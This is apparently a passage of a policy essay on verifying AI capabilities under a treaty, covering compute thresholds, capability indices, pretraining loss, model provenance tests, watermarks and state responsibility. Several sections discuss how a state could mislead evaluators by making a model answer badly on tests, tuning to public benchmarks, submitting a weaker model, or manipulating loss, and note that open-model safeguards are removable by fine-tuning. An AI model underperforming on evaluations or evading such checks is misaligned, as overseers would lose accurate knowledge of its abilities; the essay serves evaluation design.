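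According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. The forum user backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026) notes that Anthropic later confirmed that this includes post-training, and considers the finding very bad news for treaties that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that the strongest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could have taken more, since the claim covers only "most" models. Even so, a model well ahead of State D's may have used no more than three times as much computation.

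Anthropic now recommends a threshold lower than 10^26 FLOP. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the 10^26 threshold on its own can miss capable models. He said it had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, outside the rules. He expects a lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

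*Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) proposes a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but only for developers that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It adds that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later. The financial test exempts small companies, but it would also exempt State C, whose run cost about $23 million, so a treaty that adopted the FLOP figure would have to drop that test.

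Better methods are a reason to lower a compute threshold, but growing investment is a reason to raise it, because more developers can afford large runs each year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to either cope with many models or raise the threshold over time. Under the FRONTIER Act, the regulator could raise the threshold but not lower it. That makes sense for a law meant to cover a few leading companies, but each increase would make it easier for a state to build a capable model unnoticed.

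OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any post-training. Better algorithms reduce this loss, just as more computation does. Loss is a property of the weights, so a copy of a model has the same loss in every country. Kaplan supports shared measures of this kind but warns that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. Loss would also miss most of what State B did, because its engineers started with a model that Alibaba had already pre-trained.

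## What capability tests record, and why they catch diffusion

A treaty body that tests models instead of counting computation must first decide which model to test. It could test the best model available in a state, the best model that state bodies run, or the best model developed there. The table shows how many ECI points below the frontier each of the four example states would be under each choice, if its government uses only the model described earlier.

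| | State A | State B | State C | State D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model available | 8 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Best model state bodies run | 8 | many more | 4 | 15 |
| Best model developed there | none | many more | 4 | 15 |

The top row is nearly the same for every state because States B and D can download State A's model. If paid access to closed models also counted, the gap would be zero for any state whose residents can subscribe to the best one.

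Availability is therefore a poor basis for tiers. Suppose the threshold for a stricter tier is 10 points below the frontier and the best open-weight model is 12 points below it. No state that relies on downloads is in the stricter tier. If someone then publishes a model 8 points below the frontier, every state with an internet connection enters the stricter tier that day, including states with no AI chips.

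Scores from Epoch AI show that a line 8 points below the frontier would have had this effect in 2026. When Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February, the best open-weight model, Kimi K2.5, fell 8.4 points behind, so all the states relying on downloads would have left the stricter tier. On 7 April Z.ai published GLM-5.1, which was 7.8 points behind the best closed model, so they would all have returned. A 10-point line would not have separated them either, because the gap never exceeded 9.5 points between January and late April and every state would have stayed in the stricter tier.

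The other two readings avoid these mass graduations but require more information. Anyone can test a public file, but only an inspector can find out what a ministry runs on its servers. What the ministry runs can also change quickly, and State D's government could gain seven points in a day by replacing its own model with State A's. To apply the third reading, a treaty body would need proof of who built a model, and a rule on whether State C "developed" a model that another country's company had pre-trained.

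### How the ECI combines benchmarks

A single benchmark stops being useful once the best models all score near 100%. The ECI combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, so that harder tests can take over from easier ones. The statistical method comes from education, where examiners may need to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central formula:

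expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability (its ECI), and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope, α, determines how quickly the score rises with capability.

Epoch estimates all these numbers together from a large table of test results. A benchmark counts as difficult if models that do well elsewhere do badly on it, and a model counts as capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks. This works because many models have taken some of the same tests.

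The WeirdML and ARC-AGI benchmarks have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. The table shows the formula's predicted scores for an open-weight model and a closed one, both released in April 2026.

| Benchmark | Slope | Kimi K2.6 (ECI 151.6) | GPT-5.5 Pro (ECI 159.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | 0.08 | 62% | 75% |
| ARC-AGI | 0.21 | 79% | 95% |

Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Every other score is an estimate, often a rough one. A tier line at 149.4, 10 points below GPT-5.5 Pro, would fall inside the 90% interval for Kimi K2.6, which runs from 148.4 to 159.3. A treaty would therefore have to specify whether a state moves up a tier when its model is probably over the line or only when it is almost certainly over. K2.6 would meet only the first standard. However, K2.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro may share some of the error, which would make the gap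 between them more certain than their separate intervals suggest.

The calculation uses only test results and requires no assumptions about who trained a model, when, or with how much computation. A model that a state spent years building gets the same score as one it just downloaded if both answer equally well. Capability tests therefore catch diffusion but cannot distinguish it from domestic development.

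### Three ways to misjudge an acquired model

Developers can tune a distilled student to well-known public tests, as the results from Qwen2.5 and from rewording test questions suggested. Under the ECI formula, tuning that raised a score from 50% to 60% would increase the capability implied by that score by about two points on ARC-AGI but five on WeirdML, because WeirdML's slope is shallower. Combining many benchmarks dilutes the error, but Epoch will score a model that has as few as four results between 10% and 90%, so a state that could choose its own four tests could easily mislead a treaty body. Testers should choose the benchmarks themselves and keep some questions private. They could also score the public and private tests separately, since a much higher public score would suggest tuning.

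An average can also hide strength in one field, as it would for State B's mathematics. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cyber skills. For the first two, Epoch keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates the model's capability from that field's benchmarks alone. A model with a general ECI of 155 might have a mathematics ECI of 160.

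The general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI added 34 for the cyber index. Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend on an earlier version built from about fifteen benchmarks. AISI's separate cyber tests also detect abilities that a general index could miss. On 70 narrow tasks, AISI found DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released five months earlier.

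Separate indices have drawbacks too. Epoch scales each one to rise at the same overall pace as the general ECI, so a fixed line on the cyber index would not correspond to a fixed level of danger. Adding lines also makes it more likely that a state is misclassified. If a treaty used tests in five fields, each with an independent 5% chance of wrongly placing a state over the line, it would misplace about 23% of the states that belonged below all five.

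A government could also submit a weaker model than its best. The gap between public and private models can be large even at a company that sells its models. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), 机器之心's Chinese account of Kaplan's article on measuring capability, reports that Anthropic's strongest unreleased model scored 186.3 in November 2026 on the AECI, the company's own version of the ECI. That was seven points above Fable 5.2, its strongest public model. Anthropic published the score voluntarily, which a secretive government would not do.

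A state could also submit its best model but make it answer badly. According to the same account, Kaplan argues that this hurts a company, which must either sell a worse product or lie to auditors. A government that does not sell its model would not lose customers. If testers had the weights, they could train the model briefly on similar questions and see whether its score jumped, which would suggest that it already had the ability.

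None of this helps State A, because testers can download the same file and run it themselves. State C could hide its improvements by submitting the original Kimi K3, but it could not make K3 itself look weak. A treaty body that suspected such a substitution would have to go back to input indicators and ask how State C had used 11 million rented chip-hours.

### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss would avoid some of the trouble with benchmarks. Testers give the model text it has not seen, record the probability it assigned to each actual next token, and average the negative logarithms of those probabilities. Perplexity expresses the same result as a number of equally likely options, so a perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

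Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) proposes that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity and not cross one until they can better understand and monitor their models. Perplexity summarises a broad range of abilities in one number, and it does not reach a ceiling as quickly as most benchmarks. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

The last of these advantages is also the weakness Kaplan warned about, since loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds. The table uses figures from 机器之心's account. OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different data, so the loss figures are comparable only within each company.

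| Model | Developer | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |

o3 is 22 points more capable than GPT-4o, but their losses are almost the same. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower (better) loss than o3 but is 12 points less capable. A limit set between the two models' losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3.

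A given fall in loss also does not always correspond to the same gain in capability. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, which evaluates AI models, analysed OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The ECI's rise did not speed up as much.

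Loss is also easy to manipulate. A developer can make loss look worse by changing how it runs the final part of pre-training, without harming the finished model. Customers don't choose a model for its loss, so the developer gives up almost nothing by doing this.

If State C's further training were mostly reinforcement learning, its model would have about the same pretraining loss as State A's despite scoring four ECI points higher. Loss is more useful for State D, which pre-trains its own models, because inspectors could use it to forecast how strong the next one might become.

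### Measuring the increment over the public baseline

A treaty body could instead measure how far a national model is ahead of what everyone can download:

increment = national model's score − public baseline on the same date

In the running example, if the frontier is at 160, the public baseline is at 152. The table also shows what would happen if someone then published an open-weight model five points better.

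| | Score | Increment | Increment after a better public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 152 | 0 | 0 if it downloads the new model, −5 if it does not |
| State C | 156 | +4 | −1 |
| State D | 145 | −7 | −12 |

State A no longer graduates because of somebody else's work. State C is the only state with a model better than any the public can get. The formula doesn't include the frontier, so the result doesn't depend on models American companies haven't released. State B's model can also be compared with the best open model in mathematics. If its teacher was DeepSeek-R1, which is public and better at mathematics than the student, the increment there is negative too.

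State D's increment of −7 correctly shows that its model adds nothing to what it could download. But the increment does not predict how capable State D's next model will be, so a treaty concerned with future frontier developers would still need State D's compute records.

Increments also shrink quickly. Moonshot's best open-weight model scored 145.6 in November 2025, and Kimi K3 had a provisional score of 155.5 the following July, a gain of about 1.2 points a month. At that rate the public baseline would overtake State C in just over three months. A treaty could keep a state in the stricter tier for a fixed period, perhaps a year, so that inspectors had time to do useful work before the state left the tier.

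State C could also shorten the wait by publishing its model. The public baseline would rise to 156, and State C's increment would immediately fall to zero. If used alone, this measure would reward a state for releasing the capabilities that had caused concern. A treaty could prevent this by fixing the increment at its value just before publication.

A four-point increment is also small compared with the uncertainty in published ECI scores. Testers can measure it more precisely by giving both models the same questions on the same day. On a benchmark with WeirdML's slope and difficulty, the formula predicts scores of 70% for State C's model and 63% for the public baseline. With 1,000 independent questions, chance would typically shift this seven-point difference by about two percentage points, so the test would usually detect it. With 200 questions, the typical error is nearly five points,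 which is too large to detect the difference reliably. More questions would not help if the benchmark were a poor guide to general ability.

The two models would also need the same tools and the same amount of inference. AISI allowed five attempts at each of its cyber tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. A national model with that allowance could easily beat a better public model that had only one short attempt. K2-Think gained a similar advantage over its rivals in mathematics from extra planning and from choosing among three answers.

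### The public baseline in American export law

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a rule issued by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in January 2025, compares closed models with open ones. It changed the export controls on AI chips and added controls on the weights of advanced closed models, starting at 10^26 training operations. According to the National Law Review, exporters of these weights would need a licence for every destination, which BIS would likely approve for a group of allies and deny elsewhere.

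The Framework did not control published weights. It also exempted models derived from open-weight ones unless the additional training exceeded 2.5×10^25 operations or 25% of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was higher. State C's further training took 2×10^25 operations, so its model would have been exempt even though it was better than any public model. If the earlier guess for K3's training is right, the whole model's training would also have been well below 10^26 operations.

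The exemption for closed models was closer to the idea of an increment. It covered models that had taken fewer operations to train than the most advanced published open-weight model. *The Parting Blow*, an analysis by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, notes that this limit would rise as developers published larger open-weight models. Another law firm, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the exempt models as "less powerful" than the best open one, even if they took more than 10^26 operations to train.

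Models of similar capability can take very different numbers of operations to train. Epoch AI gives xAI's closed Grok 4 an ECI of 147.4 and a speculative training estimate of 5×10^26 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model released five months later, scored 146.5 with about 1/120 as many operations. Anyone could then download a model roughly as good as Grok 4, but a comparison by operations would have kept Grok 4's weights under control. GPT-5, which scored higher than both at 150, would not have been controlled if Epoch's speculative estimate of 6.6×10^25 FLOP is right. The Framework is a useful precedent for comparing models with a moving public baseline, but a treaty that copied it should measure that baseline by capability.

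The Framework is not a precedent for how such a rule works in practice, because the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Framework and had begun to rescind it. The department later told GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, that the Framework would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until a formal rulemaking was complete. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported. The law firm Pillsbury warned that companies relying on the department's promise not to enforce the Framework could still face some legal risk.

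### Danger in the baseline

A model with an increment of zero can still be dangerous. State A's open-weight model may be good enough to find and exploit weaknesses in widely used software, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox. If next year's public baseline could help an amateur make a biological weapon, State A's increment would still be zero, and State C's would have fallen even though its model was as dangerous as before.

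The best reply is that tiers are the wrong tool for a danger common to all states. If every government can download the same harmful capability, every government should have the same basic duties, such as securing its AI servers, reporting serious incidents and protecting its hospitals and power stations from attack. Heavier duties for State C would address only the additional danger from its better model.

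This reply is convincing when one copy of a model is enough to do the harm, but less so when the harm depends on scale. Suppose State D gives up on its own model and downloads State A's. Both now have an increment of zero, but State D has 156 times as many chips. At the capacity Hyperstack found for K3, State A could run about 100 slow agents at once and State D about 15,000.

AISI's result shows what a model can do with enough computing power, which a poor state may not have. AISI allowed up to 2.5 million tokens for one attempt at a cyber task. At the speed of Hyperstack's cluster with a single user, a model would take five days to write that many.

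A state also needs people who can give the model suitable tasks and recognise bad answers. The systems the model is connected to matter too. The same weights might answer letters for a tax office in one country and control laboratory equipment or plan cyber operations in another. Both would get the same score in a sealed test environment. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to ask which agencies use the model, how many staff supervise it, and which systems it can operate without human approval. Governments would probably resist questions about military and intelligence uses most strongly.

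Published country rankings don't answer these questions. Stanford HAI's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, for example, ranks countries by indicators such as research papers and private investment, which describe a country's AI sector but not what its government can do with a particular model.

Some companies have begun to measure their own use of AI in more detail. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well staff can oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to what its internal risk teams have. A treaty body could ask government agencies for similar figures, although a ministry may be less willing to admit evaluators than a company that wants to reassure regulators.

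A treaty body would do better to report the model's increment, the available chips and the model's uses separately than to combine them into one national score. A single score would require deciding how much capability a given number of chips is worth. Twice as many chips can run about twice as many copies of a model, but a thousand copies may still fail at a problem that one better model can solve. The answer would also depend on the task, since more copies help a state search millions of lines of code much more than they help it design a single experiment.

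## Tracing a model to its source and to a state

If a treaty's tiers depend on whether a state built its model or downloaded it, the treaty body cannot rely on test scores alone. It has to find out where the model's capability came from and decide whether the state is legally responsible for acquiring the model. An inspector could prove that a file in State A came from Moonshot and still not know whether the government had any role in obtaining it.

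### Comparing weights

An unchanged copy is the easiest to recognise. An inspector who can read the file calculates its checksum, a short code that depends on every byte, and compares it with the published model's checksum.

Fine-tuning changes a model's checksum but seldom hides where its weights came from. A network's internal channels have no natural order, so a developer could swap two of them throughout the model without affecting its answers. Training doesn't tend to produce such swaps because they don't improve the answers. Two models with the same starting weights therefore stay lined up channel by channel, even after long further training, while models with different random starting weights line up only by chance.

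Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, turned this into a statistical test. Every language model has a table with a row of d numbers for each token. They calculate the rotation that best maps one model's table onto the other's, then score how close it comes to a mere reordering of the columns. For unrelated models, they put the probability of a score of t or higher at

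p = d! × exp(−t² / 2)

A perfect match scores d, the number of columns. With 5,000 columns, a perfect match scores 5,000, and a score above about 275 would occur by chance less than once in a thousand comparisons. On a benchmark of related and unrelated models, Zhang and Goldstein identified every related pair at a false positive rate of 1%. Four other methods with access to the weights identified between 37% and 99% of the related pairs.

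The test also worked on models further trained on trillions of tokens. State C's run would correspond to about 32 trillion tokens on Kimi K3, so the result is less certain in that case. A developer could also deliberately rearrange the weights. Zhang and Goldstein can undo common rearrangements but concede that they might miss some combinations.

Weights can be similar without anyone having copied them. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compares how the overall size of the weights in each layer rises and falls through the network. Across more than 110 pairs, models with a shared base were the most alike, followed by models of different sizes from one developer's series. The method separated these two kinds of pair perfectly. It was less accurate at telling models in the same series from unrelated ones, though still more accurate than earlier methods.

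Comparing weights does not reveal a teacher. For State B, it would show that the student started as Qwen2.5-32B but not that it was distilled from DeepSeek-R1, because distillation transfers text rather than weights. Zhang and Goldstein treat two models with different random starting weights as unrelated, however much training data they share. A match across billions of weights is hard to explain except by copying, whereas a distilled student shares only some of its teacher's output patterns, which other models may also have.

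### Comparing answers

A state might let inspectors question its model without showing them the weights. Tests that rely on answers are clearly less reliable, as *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) points out, but they can still detect a shared origin.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test for whether one model was derived from another. The test gives both models the same random prompts and counts how often they produce the same next token. Unrelated models sometimes agree too, so the result is positive only if the pair agrees significantly more often than in comparisons with a set of control models. On more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters, 5% to 10% of positive results were wrong, and the test missed 10% to 20% of the derived models. One likely cause of false positives is that independent developers train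 on similar data.

Shared mistakes are better evidence than shared right answers that two models are related. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, select 40 multiple-choice questions that the source model consistently gets wrong in a way an unrelated model rarely does. They put the same questions to the suspect model, with the options in several orders. On 770 pairs of models, this method identified 87.8% of the related pairs at a false positive rate of 1%, while four older methods identified 7% to 19%. Much of that difference came from the way testers formatted the prompts. When every model received plain text without a chat template, *Stemma* identified 90% and the best older method 82%.

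Even with a false positive rate of 1%, a treaty body that compared State D's model with 200 unrelated public models should expect about two false matches. Zhang and colleagues advise against using their test as the sole basis for enforcement. They also assume that the model's owner is not trying to evade the test.

A developer with good records of its training can limit false positives more rigorously. Models remember text they saw late in training better than text they saw early. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses this to test whether a suspect's text is statistically independent of a particular training run. The test's false positive rate has a provable limit that doesn't depend on choosing good control models.

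Finding a teacher requires a different comparison. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, take text from each candidate teacher and measure how well two models predict it, the suspect and an earlier version of the suspect:

score = loss of the earlier version − loss of the suspect

If the suspect model learned from a teacher, its loss should have fallen most on that teacher's text. Rawat and colleagues trained 19 student models themselves and picked the right teacher out of four with near-perfect accuracy. They also picked DeepSeek-R1 out of ten candidates as the teacher of seven published models. Six of those were DeepSeek's own students, including the one that State B's model resembles. In one experiment, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher.

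These results assume that the true teacher is on the list. When Rawat and colleagues also had to decide whether any listed model had been the teacher, they detected distillation in 13 of the 19 students. In a harder test, they set the detection threshold without data from the true teacher and removed that teacher from the list. They wrongly named another model in 5 of 19 cases. The method also needs the suspect model's token probabilities and a suitable earlier version of that model, which a secretive state might not provide.

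The method's most serious weakness is that it is least reliable for closed teacher models with hidden reasoning, the cases that cause the most political trouble. When Rawat and colleagues hid R1's reasoning and used only its final answers, the method's accuracy fell to zero.

Some Chinese models call themselves Claude, a simpler sign that has received more public attention. According to Lambert, a model trained to predict the next token learns phrases that occur together in its training text, including Claude's name. Lambert takes the name as a sign that developers obtained Claude's reasoning. But a model could also pick up the name from web pages or from the outputs of another open model. The name does not show how much text the developer used or whether the text made the model more capable. It is also easy to fake, since a developer can train a model to give any name.

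### Watermarks in the teacher's text

A company that expects others to distil its model can watermark the model's text in advance. At many points in a sentence, several next words would work equally well, and the model normally uses a random number to choose between them. With a watermark, a secret key and the last few words determine that number instead. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices fit it. Claude models released since August 2026 use a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID method, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). The mark is sparser in code and factual passages, where there is less choice of words. It also doesn't identify the customer, so it could link a distilled model to Claude but not to the account that collected the text.

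A student model that trains on watermarked text learns a faint preference for the choices the watermark favours. *TextSeal* (2026) reports that three watermarks, including SynthID, passed from a teacher with 14 billion parameters to a student with 3 billion. The testers had the student's weights, but in *Watermark Basins* (2026), Chang, Elsahar and colleagues needed only the student's answers. They compared these with text that the teacher wrote under the real key and under 999 decoy keys. If the student had not trained on the marked text, the real key would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching better than every decoy.

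At a false positive rate of 0.1%, Chang and colleagues detected 79% of 1,200 student models when the watermark used a window of one token, and 45% when it used three. The best earlier method detected 29% and 1.3% respectively. A negative result doesn't prove that a model wasn't trained on marked text, because detection becomes less reliable if that text was only a small part of the training data, if the developer trained the student further, or if the testers ask about a different subject.

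A mark can pass from a teacher model to a student even if the teacher produces no text for the student to imitate. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) found that students acquired a mark from the teacher's scores alone, which is relevant to Anthropic's claim that DeepSeek used Claude as a grader. In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu and Robey (2026) choose the teacher's words to make later training on them easier to detect.

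The company that runs the teacher has the key and may compete with the developer it accuses. A treaty could require companies to deposit their keys with the treaty body before any dispute arises. Otherwise an accused state could argue that the company had searched for a key that happened to fit. Watermarks of this kind are also little use for open-weight teachers, because whoever runs the model controls how it picks words and can leave the watermark out.

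### Training records and access logs

Inspectors could answer most of these questions directly from complete training records, which would include the starting weights, the datasets, the computation used and copies of the model saved during training. Only the developer can supply these records, and a state that wanted to hide a teacher model could leave it out of them. Inspectors could compare the records with the chip-hours used, or repeat a short stretch of training from one saved copy and see whether it produces the next.

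Even honest developers may not know everything that went into their models. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) describes an automated system that traces a model's sources through papers, code and dataset descriptions. For four well-documented releases, it recovered 1,654 links that passed verification. Only 28 of these involved copied or merged weights, while in 350 another model or dataset had been used to write, filter or otherwise process training data. Nobody can calculate how many links the system missed, because no complete list exists. Adhikesaven and colleagues spent many hours trying to compile one by hand for a single model and failed.

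Access logs come from the company that sells the teacher's outputs. Anthropic used them to tie the campaigns it reported in February 2026 to named companies "with high confidence". It examined IP addresses, which identify internet connections, and the metadata attached to each request. The accounts it attributes to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times, and Anthropic traced them to specific researchers through the metadata. For Moonshot, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, the timing matched the company's published product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same behaviour on their own platforms.

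Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic's report contains no logs, does not name the other companies and does not estimate how often such methods identify the wrong customer. That mistake is a real risk because the campaigns went through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. A treaty body could ask to see the logs in confidence and compare them with records from cloud and payment companies.

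Logs can show that somebody obtained text, but not that a particular model learned from it. Anthropic linked its evidence to Moonshot without saying which Kimi model had benefited. A watermark in the finished model would help to show that it had learned from the text, but Anthropic began using one only after these campaigns.

The table applies each kind of evidence to State B, assuming that its engineers ran DeepSeek-R1 on their own chips.

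| Evidence | Whose cooperation it needs | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of weights | State B | the student started from Qwen2.5-32B |
| Multiple-choice test | State B, for access to the model | the student probably started from Qwen2.5-32B |
| Test for a teacher | State B, for token probabilities | DeepSeek-R1 was probably the teacher |
| Watermark | the teacher's developer | nothing, since State B could leave it out |
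| Training records | State B | the base model and the teacher, if the records are complete |
| Access logs | the teacher's developer | nothing, since State B sent no queries to it |

### South Korea's contest for a national model

South Korea has already had to rule on whether a model was its own. SemiAnalysis recounts that in June 2025 the government announced a project to develop a national model and later chose five teams. Two of them, led by Naver Cloud and NC AI, were eliminated after the first evaluation in January 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026).

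Naver Cloud's scores were good enough to continue. The problem was its model's vision encoder, which turns images into numbers the language model can use. Digital Today reports that critics noticed it resembled the encoder in Alibaba's Qwen, and that Naver Cloud acknowledged using Qwen's encoder. The Investor traces the borrowed weights to Qwen 2.5-VL 32B.

The ministry in charge allowed teams to use open-source components only if they showed that they had reset the weights and retrained them on their own data. It ruled that Naver Cloud had failed this test by using the Qwen encoder's weights unmodified, according to The Asia Business Daily. Naver Cloud had argued that it also had its own encoder. Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026) describes how journalists questioned the ministry about the encoder at the briefing on 15 January. The ministry did not publish each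 team's score on each criterion, BizHankook notes, so outsiders could not see how it had weighed independence against performance. Naver Cloud said it respected the decision and was not considering a second attempt. In August, LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced to the third round, Money Today (2026) reported.

The facts in this case were unusually clear because the company admitted what it had done. The dispute was over how much one foreign component should matter, and a treaty that relied on a model's origin would need a rule for that too. Qatar's Fanar-27B, India's Sarvam-M and State C's model would all fail South Korea's simple but strict rule, while State D's would pass. A model trained from reset weights on a foreign model's answers would pass any inspection of its weights, though the ministry could still object that the data was not the developer's own.

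### Chains of teachers

Inkling, the first model from Mira Murati's American company Thinking Machines, illustrates the difficulty. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the company trained it from scratch but used data generated by open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of training. The company's *Training Data Documentation* confirms that it uses synthetic data. Raschka, who analysed the release, places the Kimi data in the supervised fine-tuning at the start of post-training. Most of the post-training computation went into the reinforcement learning that followed, so Kimi's contribution to Inkling's capability may be small.

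Kimi K2.5 may itself have learned from Claude. It was already public when Anthropic accused Moonshot on 23 February 2026, so the dates are consistent with this, but Anthropic's report does not establish it. If Kimi K2.5 did learn from Claude, some of Claude's abilities went from an American company to a Chinese one and then to a second American company. Thinking Machines could truthfully name Kimi K2.5 as a teacher without knowing whether that model had learned from Claude.

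Rawat and colleagues got similarly ambiguous results when they applied their method to well-known models. The best match for Alibaba's QwQ-32B was DeepSeek-R1. For R1, OpenAI's o1 and an earlier QwQ model both ranked near the top. The best matches for OpenAI's gpt-oss were R1 and the same earlier QwQ model, which may simply mean that all three models had learned from o1. They call these results preliminary, and the gpt-oss result is especially weak because they had no suitable earlier version of the model for comparison. They also don't know which model their method would identify if one teacher wrote the text and another reworded it.

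Documents can sometimes reveal a chain of models that tests would miss. DR Tulu, an open research model, was trained on data from ScholarQA, a tool that uses Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. Adhikesaven and colleagues found chains of up to eight steps, and the developers had not known about some of the links. These chains include only documented links, so the true ones may be longer.

A treaty could reasonably require a state to declare the weights it started from and the teacher models it used directly. Requiring it to trace every earlier teacher would make its declaration depend on foreign companies' records, which the state has no power to inspect.

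### A ministry, a firm and a citizen

Suppose the treaty body has proved that a copy of Kimi K3 is running in a country. The usual starting point for deciding whether the state is responsible is the 2001 articles on state responsibility by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts often rely on them. Under Article 2, a state is responsible if an act is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

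If a ministry downloads the file, attribution is simple because Article 4 covers every organ of the state, from the army to a local council. Under Article 7, the state remains responsible even if an official acting in that capacity exceeds their authority or ignores instructions.

A subsidised firm is a harder case. Its download counts as the state's if the law has given the firm governmental powers and it was using them at the time (Article 5), or if the state instructed, directed or controlled the download (Article 8). Funding alone is not enough. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but did not attribute all their acts to it, because that would have required effective control of the operations. A general grant for AI research would therefore not make a firm's download an act of the state,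 but a contract to adapt Kimi K3 for the army probably would. The case for attribution is weaker still in South Korea, where the government had told the teams not to rely on foreign weights.

The same test applies to the distillation campaigns. Anthropic's evidence points to companies and, in DeepSeek's case, to individual researchers. Holding China responsible would require evidence that the government directed the campaigns, not just that it had general influence over the companies.

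When a private citizen downloads the file, the state is normally not responsible. That can change under Article 11 if the state later acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own. In 1980 the Court held that Iran had done this when its leaders endorsed militants' occupation of the American embassy and decided to continue it. Praising a citizen's AI project would not be nearly enough. If a ministry started running the citizen's copy, the state would be responsible for that use, but not automatically for the original download.

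Attributing an act to a state matters only if the act breaches an obligation, and no general rule of international law forbids downloading a public file. Even for distillation, the law is unclear. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that distillation is not in itself theft of a model under American law, and that false identities and other ways around access controls are easier to challenge. A treaty would first have to create an obligation that covers these acts.

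A treaty could also set its own rules of attribution, because Article 55 lets special rules replace the general ones. It could make states responsible for preventing certain acts by anyone on their territory, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does for prohibited training. Inspectors would then need to prove only that the government failed to take reasonable steps, not that it gave an order. This is workable for a training run on 10,000 chips, but applying it to a file that any citizen can download in half an hour would require more control over the internet than many governments have or should want.

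## Placing duties on those who release models or sell access

A treaty could avoid much of this investigation by placing the duties on suppliers. Inspectors would not need to find out who in State A downloaded Kimi K3 if China had to ensure that Moonshot published only models that met agreed conditions. The developers near the frontier are few and well known, whereas almost any state could receive their models. Selling access and publishing weights need different rules, because a company can close a customer's account but has no such control over weights it has published.

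### Conditions for publishing weights

The mildest condition is a test before release. In July 2026 Anthropic called for mandatory tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would cover cyber risks, biological risks and whether the model pursues goals its developers did not intend (alignment). Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt, but Anthropic gave no figure for the threshold.

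Open models need a stricter test than closed ones because users can remove their safeguards. Removing them takes only a few dozen training examples and a few minutes, according to AISI findings cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. Testers would therefore have to remove the safeguards themselves and fine-tune the model on dangerous tasks, as a determined user would. They could still miss dangerous capabilities, since better tools may make the same model more capable a year later.

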